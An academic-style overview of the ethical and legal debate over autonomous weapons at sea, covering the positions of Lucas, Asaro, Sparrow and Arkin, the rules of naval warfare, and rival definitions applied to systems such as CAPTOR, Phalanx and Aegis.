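# Autonomous weapons at sea and the human role in decisions to kill

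## The dispute and the rules of war it rests on

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Philosophers, lawyers and military officers have argued since the late 2000s about whether armed forces may use such weapons, for most of that time with aircraft in mind. War at sea differs in ways that matter to the argument. Fewer civilians are present, and a submarine that transmits risks revealing its presence. Because of this risk, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) argued in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* that an uncrewed submarine must be able to operate autonomously to be effective. They were thinking particularly of a US Navy project, an experimental vehicle meant to work underwater for long periods after launch from the shore, a ship or a larger submarine. They expected such projects to lead eventually to an uncrewed submarine capable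 of the same range of operations as a crewed one.

Suppose a navy sends out an armed vehicle of this kind. After six days out of contact, its sonar picks up a ship. The software matches the sound to an enemy destroyer in its stored library and launches a torpedo. The destroyer sinks with most of her crew. Suppose also that the two states are at war, the ship did belong to the enemy's fleet, and no other vessel was near. A crewed submarine in the same position could lawfully have fired, and her captain probably would have. What, if anything, was wrong with the attack?

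### Lucas, Asaro and Sparrow

Of the three philosophers whose answers matter most, George Lucas is the least worried about autonomous weapons. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) profile *George Lucas* lists ethics posts at the US Naval Academy, the Naval Postgraduate School and the Naval War College. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) argued that these machines need to be safe, reliable and programmed to conform to the law of war, but don't need to be ethical.

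A year later, Lucas's *Automated warfare* considered a milder underwater case. An uncrewed vehicle on a surveillance mission is tracking a rival's submarine, which flees into a marine sanctuary closed to the pursuer. A human captain would have standing orders to ask headquarters for clearance or else break off. Lucas argued that programmers can give the vehicle the same orders and so build the limits of law and morality into the mission. In the destroyer case, the vehicle has no link home and cannot ask for clearance, so the outcome depends on how well its instructions define when to hold fire.

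Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York who has also worked on neural networks and robot vision. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. In September 2009 they founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund, and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield. Popular Science's *No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space, Pleads New Robot Arms Control Committee* (2009) led with the committee's more exotic demands, which concerned space and nuclear weapons.

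ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) is broader and more cautious than that. The founders called for an urgent international discussion of arms control and proposed that it consider whether robots lower the threshold of armed conflict; a prohibition on armed autonomous systems; limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled ones; a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons; and a prohibition on robot weapons in space. The following year, a majority at a workshop in Berlin endorsed a firmer text. Its signatories, including all four founders, declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force, but allowed exceptions where automation was long customary or where people needed protection from immediate threats. By July 2014, the committee was asking for a binding treaty, as Sauer (2014) announced in *ICRAC’s new mission statement*.

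Lucas thought proposals of this sort premature and ill informed, but he and Sparrow wrote their 2016 paper on naval robots together. In a note they acknowledge that both are active in the wider debate, "albeit on different sides", and that they have deliberately committed themselves to little on it. They add that if autonomous weapons are unethical in themselves, so is their use at sea. The paper is valuable partly because Lucas and Sparrow agree in it on most of what the rules of naval war require, even though they disagree about the conclusion.

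### Four rules, at sea

Those rules belong to *jus in bello*, the moral and legal rules on how the parties may fight a war, whether or not its cause is just. Lawyers call the legal part international humanitarian law. The moral part overlaps with it but sometimes requires more.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. At sea they apply it mostly to ships rather than to individual people, as they would on land, because they can seldom strike some of those on board and spare the rest. They may attack an enemy destroyer but not a passenger ferry. They also may not attack a neutral country's frigate, even though it carries guns and looks like a warship to a sensor, so they must establish whose ship it is as well as what kind. Merchant ships are ordinarily protected, but they lose that protection if they carry enemy troops or otherwise contribute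 effectively to military action.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the harm the attacker expects to cause is excessive for the military advantage sought. A torpedo fired at a patrol boat moored beside a crowded ferry could easily fail this test. Lawyers usually count only harm to civilians, but Sparrow and Lucas hold that the moral rule also gives weight to enemy combatants' lives. Their example is an attack on a base full of enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows that the enemy has already signed a surrender effective the next day. The same reasoning would apply to a troopship at anchor. They also count damage to the sea, such as to coral reefs and fish spawning grounds, which is hard to predict because wind and tide move the wreckage.

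The duty to take precautions in attack requires all feasible steps to verify a target and to spare those protected from attack. Whether a step is feasible depends partly on the danger to the crew. The captain of a crewed submarine who is unsure of a contact could switch on active sonar, or surface and look, but either might get the crew killed, and nobody expects a crew to accept unlimited risk for the sake of certainty. Because an uncrewed vehicle has no crew at risk, Sparrow and Lucas infer that the duty may be significantly heavier for such vehicles, though they allow that losing one could endanger friendly forces relying on it.

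A person or ship put out of the fight by surrender, wounds or shipwreck is *hors de combat* and no longer a lawful target. Crews signal surrender with lights, flags and a change of posture, but some cannot. Sparrow and Lucas describe a ship so badly damaged, and listing so heavily, that it can neither fight nor signal, and they doubt that anyone may rightly fire on it, even where the law does not address the case. Sailors in the water are also out of the fight, and by long custom other vessels must rescue them, whatever the sailors' nationality, when they can do so without serious danger to themselves.

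The destroyer was an enemy warship in working order, with no civilians near her. The story so far leaves room for doubt about only one rule, the one on precautions. The software was right about the target, but it could have been right by luck, so this does not show that it did enough to check. If we assume the vehicle took every feasible precaution, the attack complied with all four rules, on an ordinary reading of them.

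### Results, and what a person is owed

Whether any objection is left depends on how one judges an act. Consequentialists judge it by its results. Deontologists hold that some acts wrong a person whatever the results, because they deny that person something he or she is owed. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) sorts the objections to these weapons into the same two groups. He disputes both the consequentialist objection that machines will never comply with the law, because they lack understanding and compassion, and the deontological objection that whoever decides to kill must be capable of suffering for it and of risking sacrifice.

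An invented example shows how much the two approaches can differ. Human crews make a thousand attacks and wrongly sink ten ships, while machines make a thousand comparable attacks and wrongly sink four. Judged by results, the machines are better, and a navy that kept its human crews would have to justify the six additional ships wrongly sunk. Someone who judges by what people are owed would ask whether the people on board received the consideration they were due in all thousand machine attacks, including the 996 that hit lawful targets. Four errors may also be too many. Sparrow and Lucas observe that morality demands perfection when the duty is to avoid taking life unnecessarily, so one might find it troubling to justify a weapon solely because it makes fewer mistakes than the alternative.

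They find the same division within *jus in bello*. If its principles exist mainly to protect noncombatants' rights, a machine that protects them as well as people do is permissible, and one that does better may even be obligatory. This reading is not purely consequentialist, because it is based on rights, but whether a navy may use the machine still depends on results. If the principles are instead demands on the person who decides to use lethal force, a machine cannot comply with them however well it performs, because the moment of attack involves no human will.

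Lucas is close to the first reading, since he asks whether the machine does at least as well as people doing similar tasks in similar circumstances. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, takes the second. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make them at all, and he does not think a good answer to the empirical question settles the moral one.

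A deontologist could accept the sinking of the destroyer by holding that the navy gave the crew everything it owed them when an officer studied the patrol area, the list of targets and the rules for opening fire, and then decided to launch. The officer made that decision days before the sinking, and about a class of ships rather than this one. Much of the disagreement between Lucas and Asaro is about whether such a decision is enough.

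### Four claims

Opponents of autonomous weapons tend to make several claims at once:

- the machines will hit the wrong targets;
- nobody will be responsible when they do;
- the killing is disrespectful even when the target is right;
- states should ban the weapons.

The *Mission Statement* has an example of the habit. One of its items proposes a prohibition for discussion, then adds that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people", without an argument connecting the two. The founders wrote such arguments elsewhere, but the gap is easy to miss, and none of the other three claims justifies a ban without further premises.

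How often an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target depends on the weapon and on where a navy uses it. One that could not tell a fighter from a farmer might still tell a military submarine from the few civilian ones, most of which work around oil rigs and seabed cables. The law already forbids attacks on the wrong targets. Schmitt (2013) accused Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban the year before, of blurring the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and the unlawful use of a lawful one. A rifle, for example, is still a lawful weapon when a soldier commits a crime by shooting civilians with it. Evidence of error supports rules about where and how navies may use autonomous weapons. It would show that the weapons are unlawful in themselves only if no one could reliably direct them at lawful targets in any setting.

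One worry is that a machine may do wrong when no person can fairly be held to account, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Asaro says this could happen because there is no identifiable operator, or because the machine behaves so unpredictably that blaming the operator would be unfair. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, argued that someone must be justly answerable for deaths in war, and concluded that deploying weapons which fail this condition is unethical. Lucas denies that there is a gap. He argues that a machine without beliefs or intentions cannot commit a war crime, and that the law already covers people and organisations who design, build or use such a machine recklessly or negligently.

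Even if Sparrow is right about the responsibility gap, lawmakers might try to close it by making the officer who launches the vehicle answerable for whatever it does. If that seemed unfair to the officer, they could make the state liable instead. Sparrow could reply that deciding in advance whom to blame does not make the blame just. This good reply supports a conclusion about what a navy ought to do, but the case for a treaty would need further argument.

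Only the claim about disrespect fully applies to the destroyer, because the target was right and there was no wrongful attack for which to hold anyone responsible. The claim rests on respect for persons, which requires treating each human being as someone whose life and standing matter, even when killing them is permissible. Yet a wrong of this kind does not automatically call for a law against it, and Sparrow and Lucas themselves note that some lawful acts are morally impermissible. Unless the wrong is absolute, saving lives might outweigh it. A treaty must also work, and Lucas predicted that many of the states whose participation matters would reject a ban, that nobody could enforce it against them, and that this would weaken respect for international law.

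Still, this claim comes closest to supporting a ban, because it could fall under an exception that Lucas himself allows. He holds that a lawful and justified mission remains so when only the means of carrying it out change, unless the new means are *mala in se*, wrong in themselves whatever their results. If killing by machine is disrespectful in that strong sense, his principle no longer protects it, and he is left with the objection that a ban would not work. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, judged the grounds for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support the demand for a prohibition.

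The case for a ban can also rest on the risk of starting or escalating a war, without any of the other three claims. The founders of ICRAC list the lowered threshold of armed conflict first, and Asaro adds arms races and fighting that escalates without any political decision. In a standoff between two fleets, a vehicle six days out of contact might open fire while its own government was trying to ease tensions. Someone who saw nothing wrong with sinking the destroyer could want the vehicle banned for that reason alone.

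## What counts as an autonomous weapon: mines, torpedoes and uncrewed ships

A treaty against autonomous weapons would have to define which weapons it covers, and this is difficult at sea. A contact mine explodes when a ship's hull strikes it, without anyone deciding that it should. If that is enough to make a weapon autonomous, navies have used autonomous weapons for well over a century. A definition that required a weapon to reason as a person does would exclude the vehicle that sank the destroyer, because it only matched a sound to a library.

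Sparrow places weapons on a spectrum, with antipersonnel mines at one end and human beings, or a machine with human abilities, at the other. He remarks that people who think of autonomous weapons as sophisticated landmines may not see why they are controversial. Those who reserve the term for machines with human abilities may be unconcerned, since engineers were a long way from building one when he wrote in 2016. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) complained that nobody had produced a coherent definition suited to the law of armed conflict, and that writers therefore often conflated legal, ethical and political arguments.

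### Weapons that already fire without an order

The torpedo that Robert Whitehead developed in the 1860s ran on a compressed-air motor and needed nobody to steer it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Sea Power in the Robotic Age* calls it the first autonomous vehicle of any kind. It was autonomous only in how it travelled, because the men who launched it had already aimed it at a ship. A craft can cross an ocean by itself while people still make every decision about targets, and a stationary weapon, such as a mine, can attack without a person deciding that it should.

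The US Navy's Mk 60, known as CAPTOR (from "encapsulated torpedo"), is a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. When its sensor detects the acoustic signature of an approaching enemy submarine, the capsule releases the torpedo. Versions came into use in 1979. Sparrow and Lucas call the system "arguably already autonomous", because no person takes part in the launch.

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar that warships carry to defend against missiles at close range. An anti-ship missile arrives too fast for a sailor to aim and fire at it, so the crew switches Phalanx on in advance and it shoots at incoming missiles its radar detects.

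Aegis connects a warship's radars and computers to its missiles. The crew normally decides what to fire at. If more missiles and aircraft are approaching than the crew can handle, they can switch to an automatic mode in which the computer assigns the targets and fires. The crew can stop it with an override.

CAPTOR differs from the two shipboard systems in two important ways. Nobody is near it when it fires, whereas Phalanx and Aegis have a crew standing by. It also attacks crewed vessels, while Phalanx normally destroys missiles and Aegis may fire at either missiles or crewed aircraft.

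### The Pentagon's definition

The US Department of Defense, in Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* describes this as the most frequently cited definition by a state, and adds that others, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, used it as the starting point for their own. The directive was due to expire at the end of 2017, but the department kept it in force and issued a revised version in 2023 that left the definition almost unchanged.

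The department contrasts these weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets an operator has already picked. A torpedo that locks onto a particular ship before launch is semi-autonomous. Phalanx is autonomous even though its crew can stop it, because the department counts supervised weapons as autonomous. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman also list Phalanx among the systems a person can override, along with the land-based Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences.

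CAPTOR meets every part of the definition, but the department excludes mines from the directive, and CAPTOR is usually called a mine, though that label is debatable. Sparrow and Lucas note that the San Remo Manual, an experts' restatement of the law of naval warfare, suggests CAPTOR is arguably a means of delivering a weapon rather than a weapon itself. If so, it is more like an unattended torpedo tube than a mine, and exempting it from the directive is harder to justify.

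According to Air University, the 2012 directive included a procedure for obtaining waivers to develop, deploy or transfer systems that might contravene the policy. Senior officials could therefore approve exceptions, and a department can rewrite its own directive without asking any other state. Some accounts overstate the directive by treating it as a ban. Issues in Science and Technology concluded in 2014 that the navy could not deploy uncrewed craft that identify and destroy vessels they presume to be hostile, though it could deploy craft that clear mines by themselves. Green (2013), in *Robot Morality*, reports a talk at which Lucas said that, under the department's guidelines, a robot may be autonomous or lethal but not both.

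### Asaro: a system without a person in the decision

Asaro defines an autonomous weapon system as any system that can target and initiate potentially lethal force "without direct human supervision and direct human involvement in lethal decision-making". Remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator do not meet this definition because people control the targeting and firing, even though the aircraft can take off, land and circle a point by themselves.

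Asaro chose the word "system" because its parts may be far apart. In his example, a computer almost anywhere in the world uses information from a surveillance drone to direct a strike by a guided weapon elsewhere. An inspector who examined only the guided weapon would find nothing unusual. Sparrow and Lucas expect navies to build similarly dispersed systems underwater, with large arrays of seabed sensors passing targeting information to a smaller number of armed vehicles waiting nearby. A treaty that defined the banned weapon as a vehicle or a torpedo could fail to cover such an arrangement, but Asaro's definition would cover it.

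His wording is less clear about Phalanx. The crew supervises the gun but takes no part in the individual decision to fire, so Phalanx is autonomous if a system need only lack either supervision or involvement, but not if it must lack both. Later in the article Asaro leans towards the wider reading, under which a system is autonomous if it can initiate lethal force without a specific and deliberate decision by a human operator or supervisor. This definition concerns what a system can do, so it would seem to cover Phalanx even if shooting down a missile is not lethal force, because the gun could also hit an aircraft that strayed into its path. He accepts that negotiators might exempt some borderline cases, including missile defences.

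A contact mine certainly initiates lethal force without anyone's decision, and Asaro counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons. But it is doubtful that the mine does any "targeting", since it explodes against whatever touches it. Crootof deals with this by requiring that the weapon act on conclusions it derives from information it has gathered. A mine with a contact fuse hardly reaches a conclusion, whereas CAPTOR has to distinguish one sound from another before it fires.

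### Sparrow: uncertainty about what it will attack

In 2016, Sparrow set two conditions for calling a weapon autonomous. First, it must be able to find possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. Second, it must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about which objects or people it will attack and why. He considers the first condition consistent with the Pentagon's definition, and he added the second to separate the weapons that worry him from merely automatic ones such as Phalanx.

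The words "and why" matter because people can be unsure which target a weapon will hit and still know why it fires. Someone who lays a contact mine doesn't know which ship will set it off, but knows that it will explode because something struck it. Phalanx follows more complicated rules, but an engineer could still explain each burst of fire by the speed and course of its target. Sparrow is interested in machines whose behaviour we would struggle to explain without talking as if they had reasons. His clearest example is a weapon whose behaviour depends largely on machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, but he also means to include other sufficiently complex robots.

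If CAPTOR's torpedo leaves its capsule whenever a sound matches a stored signature, its behaviour is about as explicable as that of Phalanx, and CAPTOR is probably not autonomous on Sparrow's definition. Yet in their paper from the same year, Sparrow and Lucas call it arguably autonomous because nobody takes part in the launch. These statements are compatible only if "autonomous" has a wider meaning in the joint paper than in Sparrow's own.

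Making uncertainty part of the definition creates a larger problem, because a navy could escape a treaty written in Sparrow's terms by simplifying its software. Suppose the vehicle that sank the destroyer had used a classifier trained on thousands of recordings, and nobody could say exactly which features of a sound it relied on. It would count as autonomous. If engineers then replaced the classifier with a fixed list of forty signatures, the vehicle would be easier to predict and might no longer count, although the destroyer's crew would die in the same way, with no more human attention to their deaths than before.

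Sparrow could answer that this makes little difference, because the simpler the software, the better an officer who launches the vehicle knows what it will attack, and the more plausible it is to say that the officer chose the target. He also calls his definition rough and ready. He meant it to pick out an interesting category of weapons without settling what machine autonomy is, and it works well enough for that. It would be harder to use in a treaty, because states would have to agree on how much uncertainty is too much, and an inspector would need to see the code.

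### Lucas: "automated" warfare

Lucas uses the word "autonomous" freely in his 2014 article, but its title, *Automated warfare*, suits the way he describes the machines. In one example, a surveillance vehicle pursues a submarine to the edge of a marine sanctuary, following much the same decision tree as human commanders would have followed in earlier years. He calls such missions "highly scripted" and says the vehicle has about as much autonomy as the human commander of a crewed vessel on the same task. He treats autonomy as the latitude that orders leave, so a captain under strict orders has little of it, as does a machine with the same orders in its software.

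Philosophers often use "autonomous" in a more demanding sense. *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, written from a British military perspective, argues that people widely misuse the word and that this creates unwarranted public fears. It traces the word to the Greek for "self-governing" and notes that Immanuel Kant understood autonomy as the ability to impose moral law on oneself. No torpedo does this, and the word "automated" has the advantage of not suggesting a moral agent. Lucas argued in 2013 that the language of morality and ethics was confusing the debate about new military technology.

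Engineers use the two words differently, Asaro explains. They call a machine automated if it repeats a structured routine with little feedback, as a dishwasher does, and autonomous if it uses sensors to cope with an open and changing environment, as a self-driving car does. By that standard, a long-range underwater vehicle is autonomous even if its owners script the mission tightly. Asaro adds that all such systems, whatever they are called, follow instructions that are almost entirely fixed, so he and Lucas agree on much of how the machines work. But "automated" applies to every weapon discussed so far, including the contact mine, so lawmakers cannot use the word to distinguish among them.

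### The same weapons under each definition

In the table, people have sent the cruise missile at a particular target, the loitering torpedo searches an area for a ship matching its instructions, and the uncrewed submarine is out of contact, like the vehicle in the destroyer case. Sparrow himself excludes Phalanx, and *Sea Power in the Robotic Age* gives it as an example of an autonomous weapon under the directive. The other verdicts come from applying the wording of each definition to the weapon.

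| Weapon | Asaro | Directive 3000.09 | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Doubtful, if it does no targeting | Outside its scope | No |
| CAPTOR | Yes | Fits the definition, but exempt if it is a mine | Probably not |
| Phalanx, switched on | Only on the wider reading | Yes | No |
| Aegis, automatic mode | Only on the wider reading | Yes | Probably not |
| Cruise missile | No | No, semi-autonomous | No |
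| Loitering torpedo | Yes | Yes | Depends on the software |
| Armed uncrewed submarine | Yes | Yes | Depends on the software |

None of the definitions counts the cruise missile as autonomous, and the most serious disagreement is over weapons that navies already rely on. A ban based on the directive's definition would cover Phalanx and Aegis unless it exempted them, and few navies would give up their defence against missiles to obtain a treaty. A ban based on Sparrow's definition would cover neither system. One based on Asaro's would have to exempt them explicitly, unless it used the narrower reading of his definition.

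The choice also affects whether autonomous weapons seem new. According to Green, Lucas said in 2013 that autonomous military robots with lethal capabilities did not yet exist. Crootof's title states the opposite, and if CAPTOR counts, such weapons had existed for more than thirty years by 2013. Someone who accepts CAPTOR but rejects the armed uncrewed submarine needs to name a morally important difference. The submarine's ability to move is a weak candidate by itself, since, as Sparrow and Lucas suggest, an autonomous torpedo is just a "swimming" mine. A better candidate is that the submarine hunts for months over a wide area and meets many more kinds of vessel.

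### When has a person selected the target?

Both the directive and Sparrow's definition depend on who chooses the target, which is less definite than it looks in the table. An officer who tracks an enemy frigate for an hour and then fires a torpedo at it has selected that ship. If the officer instead sends out a loitering torpedo to sink any frigate of the same class within fifty miles during the next month, the officer has selected a kind of ship, and the torpedo's software will select the particular one.

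But if the officer knows that only one frigate of that class is in the area, the order selects that ship almost as surely as the direct shot did. If there might be ten, the order leaves open which one will be attacked. The officer's decision determines less as the area grows, the wait lengthens and more ships fit the description. Lawyers who describe semi-autonomous weapons as attacking "categories of targets" that a person has chosen could even call the loitering torpedo semi-autonomous, along with the vehicle that sank the destroyer. That would stretch the category too far, because it would then include nearly any weapon with a list of targets, and the department's distinction would no longer be useful.

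Manufacturers can exploit the same loose definitions to satisfy both buyers who want autonomy and diplomats who want human control. The Israeli company that builds Harpy, a weapon that loiters in the air and attacks radars, has claimed that a person always takes part in acquiring the target, but its promotional material presents Harpy as detecting, attacking and destroying radars autonomously.

### Armed craft with nobody aboard

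An uncrewed vessel may carry weapons without being an autonomous weapon system. Since 2009, Israel has deployed the Protector, a nine-metre armed boat that operators control remotely. The US Navy tested a boat called the Spartan Scout with heavy machine guns as early as 2002 and fired missiles from it in 2012. According to Sparrow and Lucas, the boat could run by remote control or semi-autonomously. The navy also tried software that lets one person oversee several boats as they swarm to intercept an enemy vessel. Such software steers the boats, but a person can still make the decision to shoot.

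Ukraine has since used uncrewed boats in combat on a much larger scale. From 2022 it sent boats packed with explosives against Russian warships in the Black Sea, typically with an operator steering by video link. As long as the operator picks the ship, such a boat is not autonomous under any of the definitions in the table, even though it destroys itself in the attack. If jamming cuts the link after the operator has chosen a ship, and software merely holds the boat on course, the boat resembles a torpedo that has locked on, and the Pentagon would class it as semi-autonomous. If the link fails earlier and the software searches for a ship to attack, the boat is an autonomous weapon under the directive, though its hull and warhead may be the same.

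Sparrow describes several pressures towards autonomy, including the danger of losing the link to a remote operator. Satellite bandwidth limits how many remotely piloted craft a force can operate at once, and an enemy would probably attack the satellites early in a major war. Some engagements are over before a person can react. Operators also cost money, and they grow bored and make mistakes on long patrols. A navy can resist these pressures more easily on the surface than underwater, where a signal may give the vehicle away.

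The uncrewed underwater vehicles that the US Navy owned or was developing in 2016 were mostly for reconnaissance, surveying and mine clearance, though the Pentagon had begun seeking an anti-submarine capability for the large experimental vehicle that Sparrow and Lucas mainly have in mind. An article in Issues in Science and Technology had earlier proposed stationing armed underwater vehicles near North Korea or the Taiwan Strait, bringing some to the surface in a crisis as a show of force and then hiding them again. The proposal does not specify whether a person or the vehicle itself would decide to fire, and a navy could build the same hull for either arrangement.

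A computer may choose the targets even on a vessel with people aboard. Sparrow and Lucas imagine a submarine whose computer navigates and selects what to attack, while human engineers on board maintain the mechanical and hydraulic systems. They found almost no discussion of such vessels. They add that, on some accounts, any ship carrying Phalanx or Aegis already belongs to a related class, in which people command the vessel but some of its weapons select their own targets.

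## Lucas: delegation is permissible if the machine is reliable enough

A navy delegates when it sends out a vehicle that selects its own targets and can start an attack without a human judgement on that attack. Lucas thinks this is permissible if the machine keeps to the law of war at least as reliably as people would. In 2013 he set out the conditions as eleven "precepts", which he offered as a summary of what the parties to the debate already agreed on. He wanted them to work as soft law, meaning standards that people in a field adopt by consensus without a treaty. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, which Lucas wrote with Marchant, Allenby, Ronald Arkin and others, had suggested this approach. Lucas took his standard of performance from Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

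### The argument step by step

The precepts are rules, and Lucas leaves some of the reasoning behind them implicit. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. The rules of war protect people and things that nobody may attack, and limit the force that armed forces may use against the rest.
2. Whether an attack keeps to those rules depends on what the attacker does, whatever it feels or understands.
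3. A machine can therefore keep to them without being a moral agent.
4. Changing only the means does not make a lawful and justified mission wrong, unless the new means are already banned or wrong in themselves.
5. So a navy may put a machine in the place of a crew once it has shown that the machine keeps to the rules at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances.

Lucas states the last two steps outright. His argument depends mostly on the claim that only conduct matters, which he asserts more than he defends. His reasons are mainly practical. He argues that a machine that reasons morally is a distant and speculative project, whereas engineers can write a specification for one that is safe, reliable and lawful. These reasons help engineers decide what to build, but someone who thinks the rules are directed at the person who decides to kill will want to know why a lawful result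 is enough.

The claim has some support in how people ordinarily apply the rules. A captain who hates the enemy and enjoys sinking a destroyer breaks none of the four rules if the destroyer is a lawful target and he takes proper care. A court considers intention when deciding whether an unlawful attack was a crime, but this attack was lawful.

### Showing that the machine is reliable

Lucas calls his standard the modified "Arkin test" and compares it to the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. He concedes that calling it a test of morality is somewhat misleading, because it measures compliance with the law. Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) had used a similar phrase, "ethical Turing Test", to describe what a robot soldier would have to be able to do.

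The precepts place most of the burden on the people who build and buy the machine. They must set numerical benchmarks in advance for human performance under the conditions where they expect to use the machine, and it must meet or exceed those benchmarks. Procurement officials must include the benchmarks in their specifications. Everyone involved, from researchers to users, must attend a legal course of at least eight hours and sign a copy of the precepts. Lucas would have people prosecuted for skipping or falsifying the tests, and would require compensation for errors that remain after proper care. The requirement about expected conditions matters most to a commander, because tests conducted only in the open Atlantic would not license a vehicle's use in the crowded and shallow Baltic.

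This is a demanding standard. If human crews wrongly attack one contact in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a machine's error rate is lower. The human rate is also hard to establish, because submarines have sunk very few warships since 1945. A navy would have to measure its crews in exercises, where nobody expects to die, and if fear causes mistakes, the exercises will understate the crews' error rate in war. Tests could also understate the machine's error rate if the testers try less hard to fool it than an enemy would. These difficulties don't refute Lucas, who permits the machine only once someone has shown that it is good enough, but they suggest that few machines could be shown to meet the standard for a long wartime patrol.

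### The precept on oversight

One precept, an idea Lucas credits to Asaro, is hard to reconcile with the others. It prohibits delegating the decision to attack "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight". If oversight means that somebody is watching and could intervene, the vehicle that sank the destroyer did not meet this requirement, however reliable it was, because it had been out of contact for six days. Lucas's position would then be much closer to Asaro's than his other precepts suggest.

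If oversight includes writing the orders, approving the list of targets and launching the vehicle, the vehicle satisfies the precept. But nearly every other weapon would too, since somebody always launches it, so the precept would forbid very little. This looser reading fits better with Lucas's statement that a machine may be "substituted for" human agents. It also fits his scripted surveillance vehicle in *Automated warfare*, although that vehicle could request clearance from headquarters. How reliable a machine must be matters most on the looser reading, because the stricter one rules out a vehicle beyond contact however reliable it is.

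### Arkin's case against human crews

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, starts from the record of human soldiers, which he calls dismal. The explanations he lists for war crimes include revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders, pressure to produce a high body count and contempt for the enemy. He doesn't think more training will be enough, because modern war puts people in conditions in which "no human being was ever designed to function".

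Arkin's first listed advantage is that a machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, even if it is destroyed as a result. It also need not feel fear or anger. It may have better sensors than a person's eyes and ears, and it can combine information from many sources more quickly. Arkin also expects machines that work alongside soldiers to record and report the soldiers' violations.

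That advantage exists only if the owner is willing to risk losing the machine for the sake of civilians. A navy that has paid for a large armed submarine may well program it to fire before an enemy can destroy it. Sparrow and Lucas give a reasonable argument for doing so, which is that friendly forces may be relying on the submarine.

Arkin's naval example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. He attributes the error to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. This is good evidence that people misread accurate data in combat, but weaker evidence for taking the decision away from them. A clearer display might have prevented the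 mistake, and software with a bad rule for identifying hostile aircraft could also have shot down the airliner, even though stress doesn't affect software.

Emotions can also restrain people, and a machine without anger also lacks mercy. Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) concluded that fully autonomous weapons would fail legal standards and weaken non-legal safeguards for civilians, including compassion. Lucas can reply that his standard is compliance with the law, not mercy beyond what the law requires. The objection is harder for Arkin to answer because he aims to save civilians, and some civilians have survived because a soldier who could lawfully have fired did not want to.

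Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" to keep a machine within the rules, a separate check between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. The governor compares the proposed attack with stored prohibitions from the law of war and obligations from the mission orders. It blocks the attack unless the orders call for it and no prohibition applies. It also estimates the damage to civilians and can look for a less destructive way of attacking the same target. In the destroyer case, a governor on the vehicle could have blocked the torpedo if the contact was inside neutral waters. It could not have corrected the sonar software if the software had mistaken a ferry for a destroyer, because the governor relies on the same identification.

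Arkin claims less for this work than his critics sometimes imply. He describes it as "baby-steps" towards the goal, and his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He thinks machines can eventually outperform people at obeying the law, "but not soon and not easily", and chiefly in narrow situations in wars between states. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, so his essay supports research more strongly than it supports deploying these weapons at sea.

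### From permission to duty

Lucas goes further and holds that using a machine is "morally required" whenever it promises both lower risk to one's own people and better compliance with the law. Arkin suggests something similar. He points out that Human Rights Watch had itself described a moral imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities, and reasons that an attacker who must choose the more accurate bomb should also have to choose the more accurate robot.

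The requirement combines two duties. A military must use whichever available means is likely to comply most closely with the law, and it owes its own forces "every possible minimization of risk" on a lawful and justified mission. Lucas doesn't rank these duties, so it is unclear what a navy should do if a machine would protect civilians better but endanger more of its own sailors, perhaps because the machine often fails and leaves a convoy exposed.

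Lucas's argument also runs into difficulty when supervised machines are available. If a machine with a human supervisor makes fewer errors than either a machine or a crew alone, then by Lucas's own principle the navy should use the supervised machine wherever it can keep a communications link. His argument would then require full autonomy only where there is no link, or where supervision makes the results worse.

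The duty to spare one's own sailors is a separate reason to delegate, because it would matter even if machines were no better than crews at obeying the law. A commander who can achieve the same lawful result without risking sailors needs a good reason to risk them. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) puts saving soldiers' lives first among the advantages of military robots and mentions underwater work in particular. Sparrow and Lucas write that removing crews from submarines wherever possible is "arguably a moral imperative", since the work is notoriously dangerous even without an enemy.

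Some people object that it is unfair to kill from safety. Lucas replies that this treats war like a joust, and that armed forces have always sought technical superiority. He is right that the rules of war don't require equal danger. But his examples are adversaries whose cause he considers plainly unjust, such as al-Qaeda, and an ordinary sailor aboard an enemy destroyer is in a different position. His reply doesn't depend on those examples and is stronger without them.

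The duty to one's own side has limits. A navy can often protect its sailors by steering a surface boat remotely, which requires no delegation. Saving sailors' lives also cannot lower the standard that the machine must meet. A vehicle that kept a hundred sailors at home but attacked ferries more often than those sailors would have fails the Arkin test, so Lucas could not permit it.

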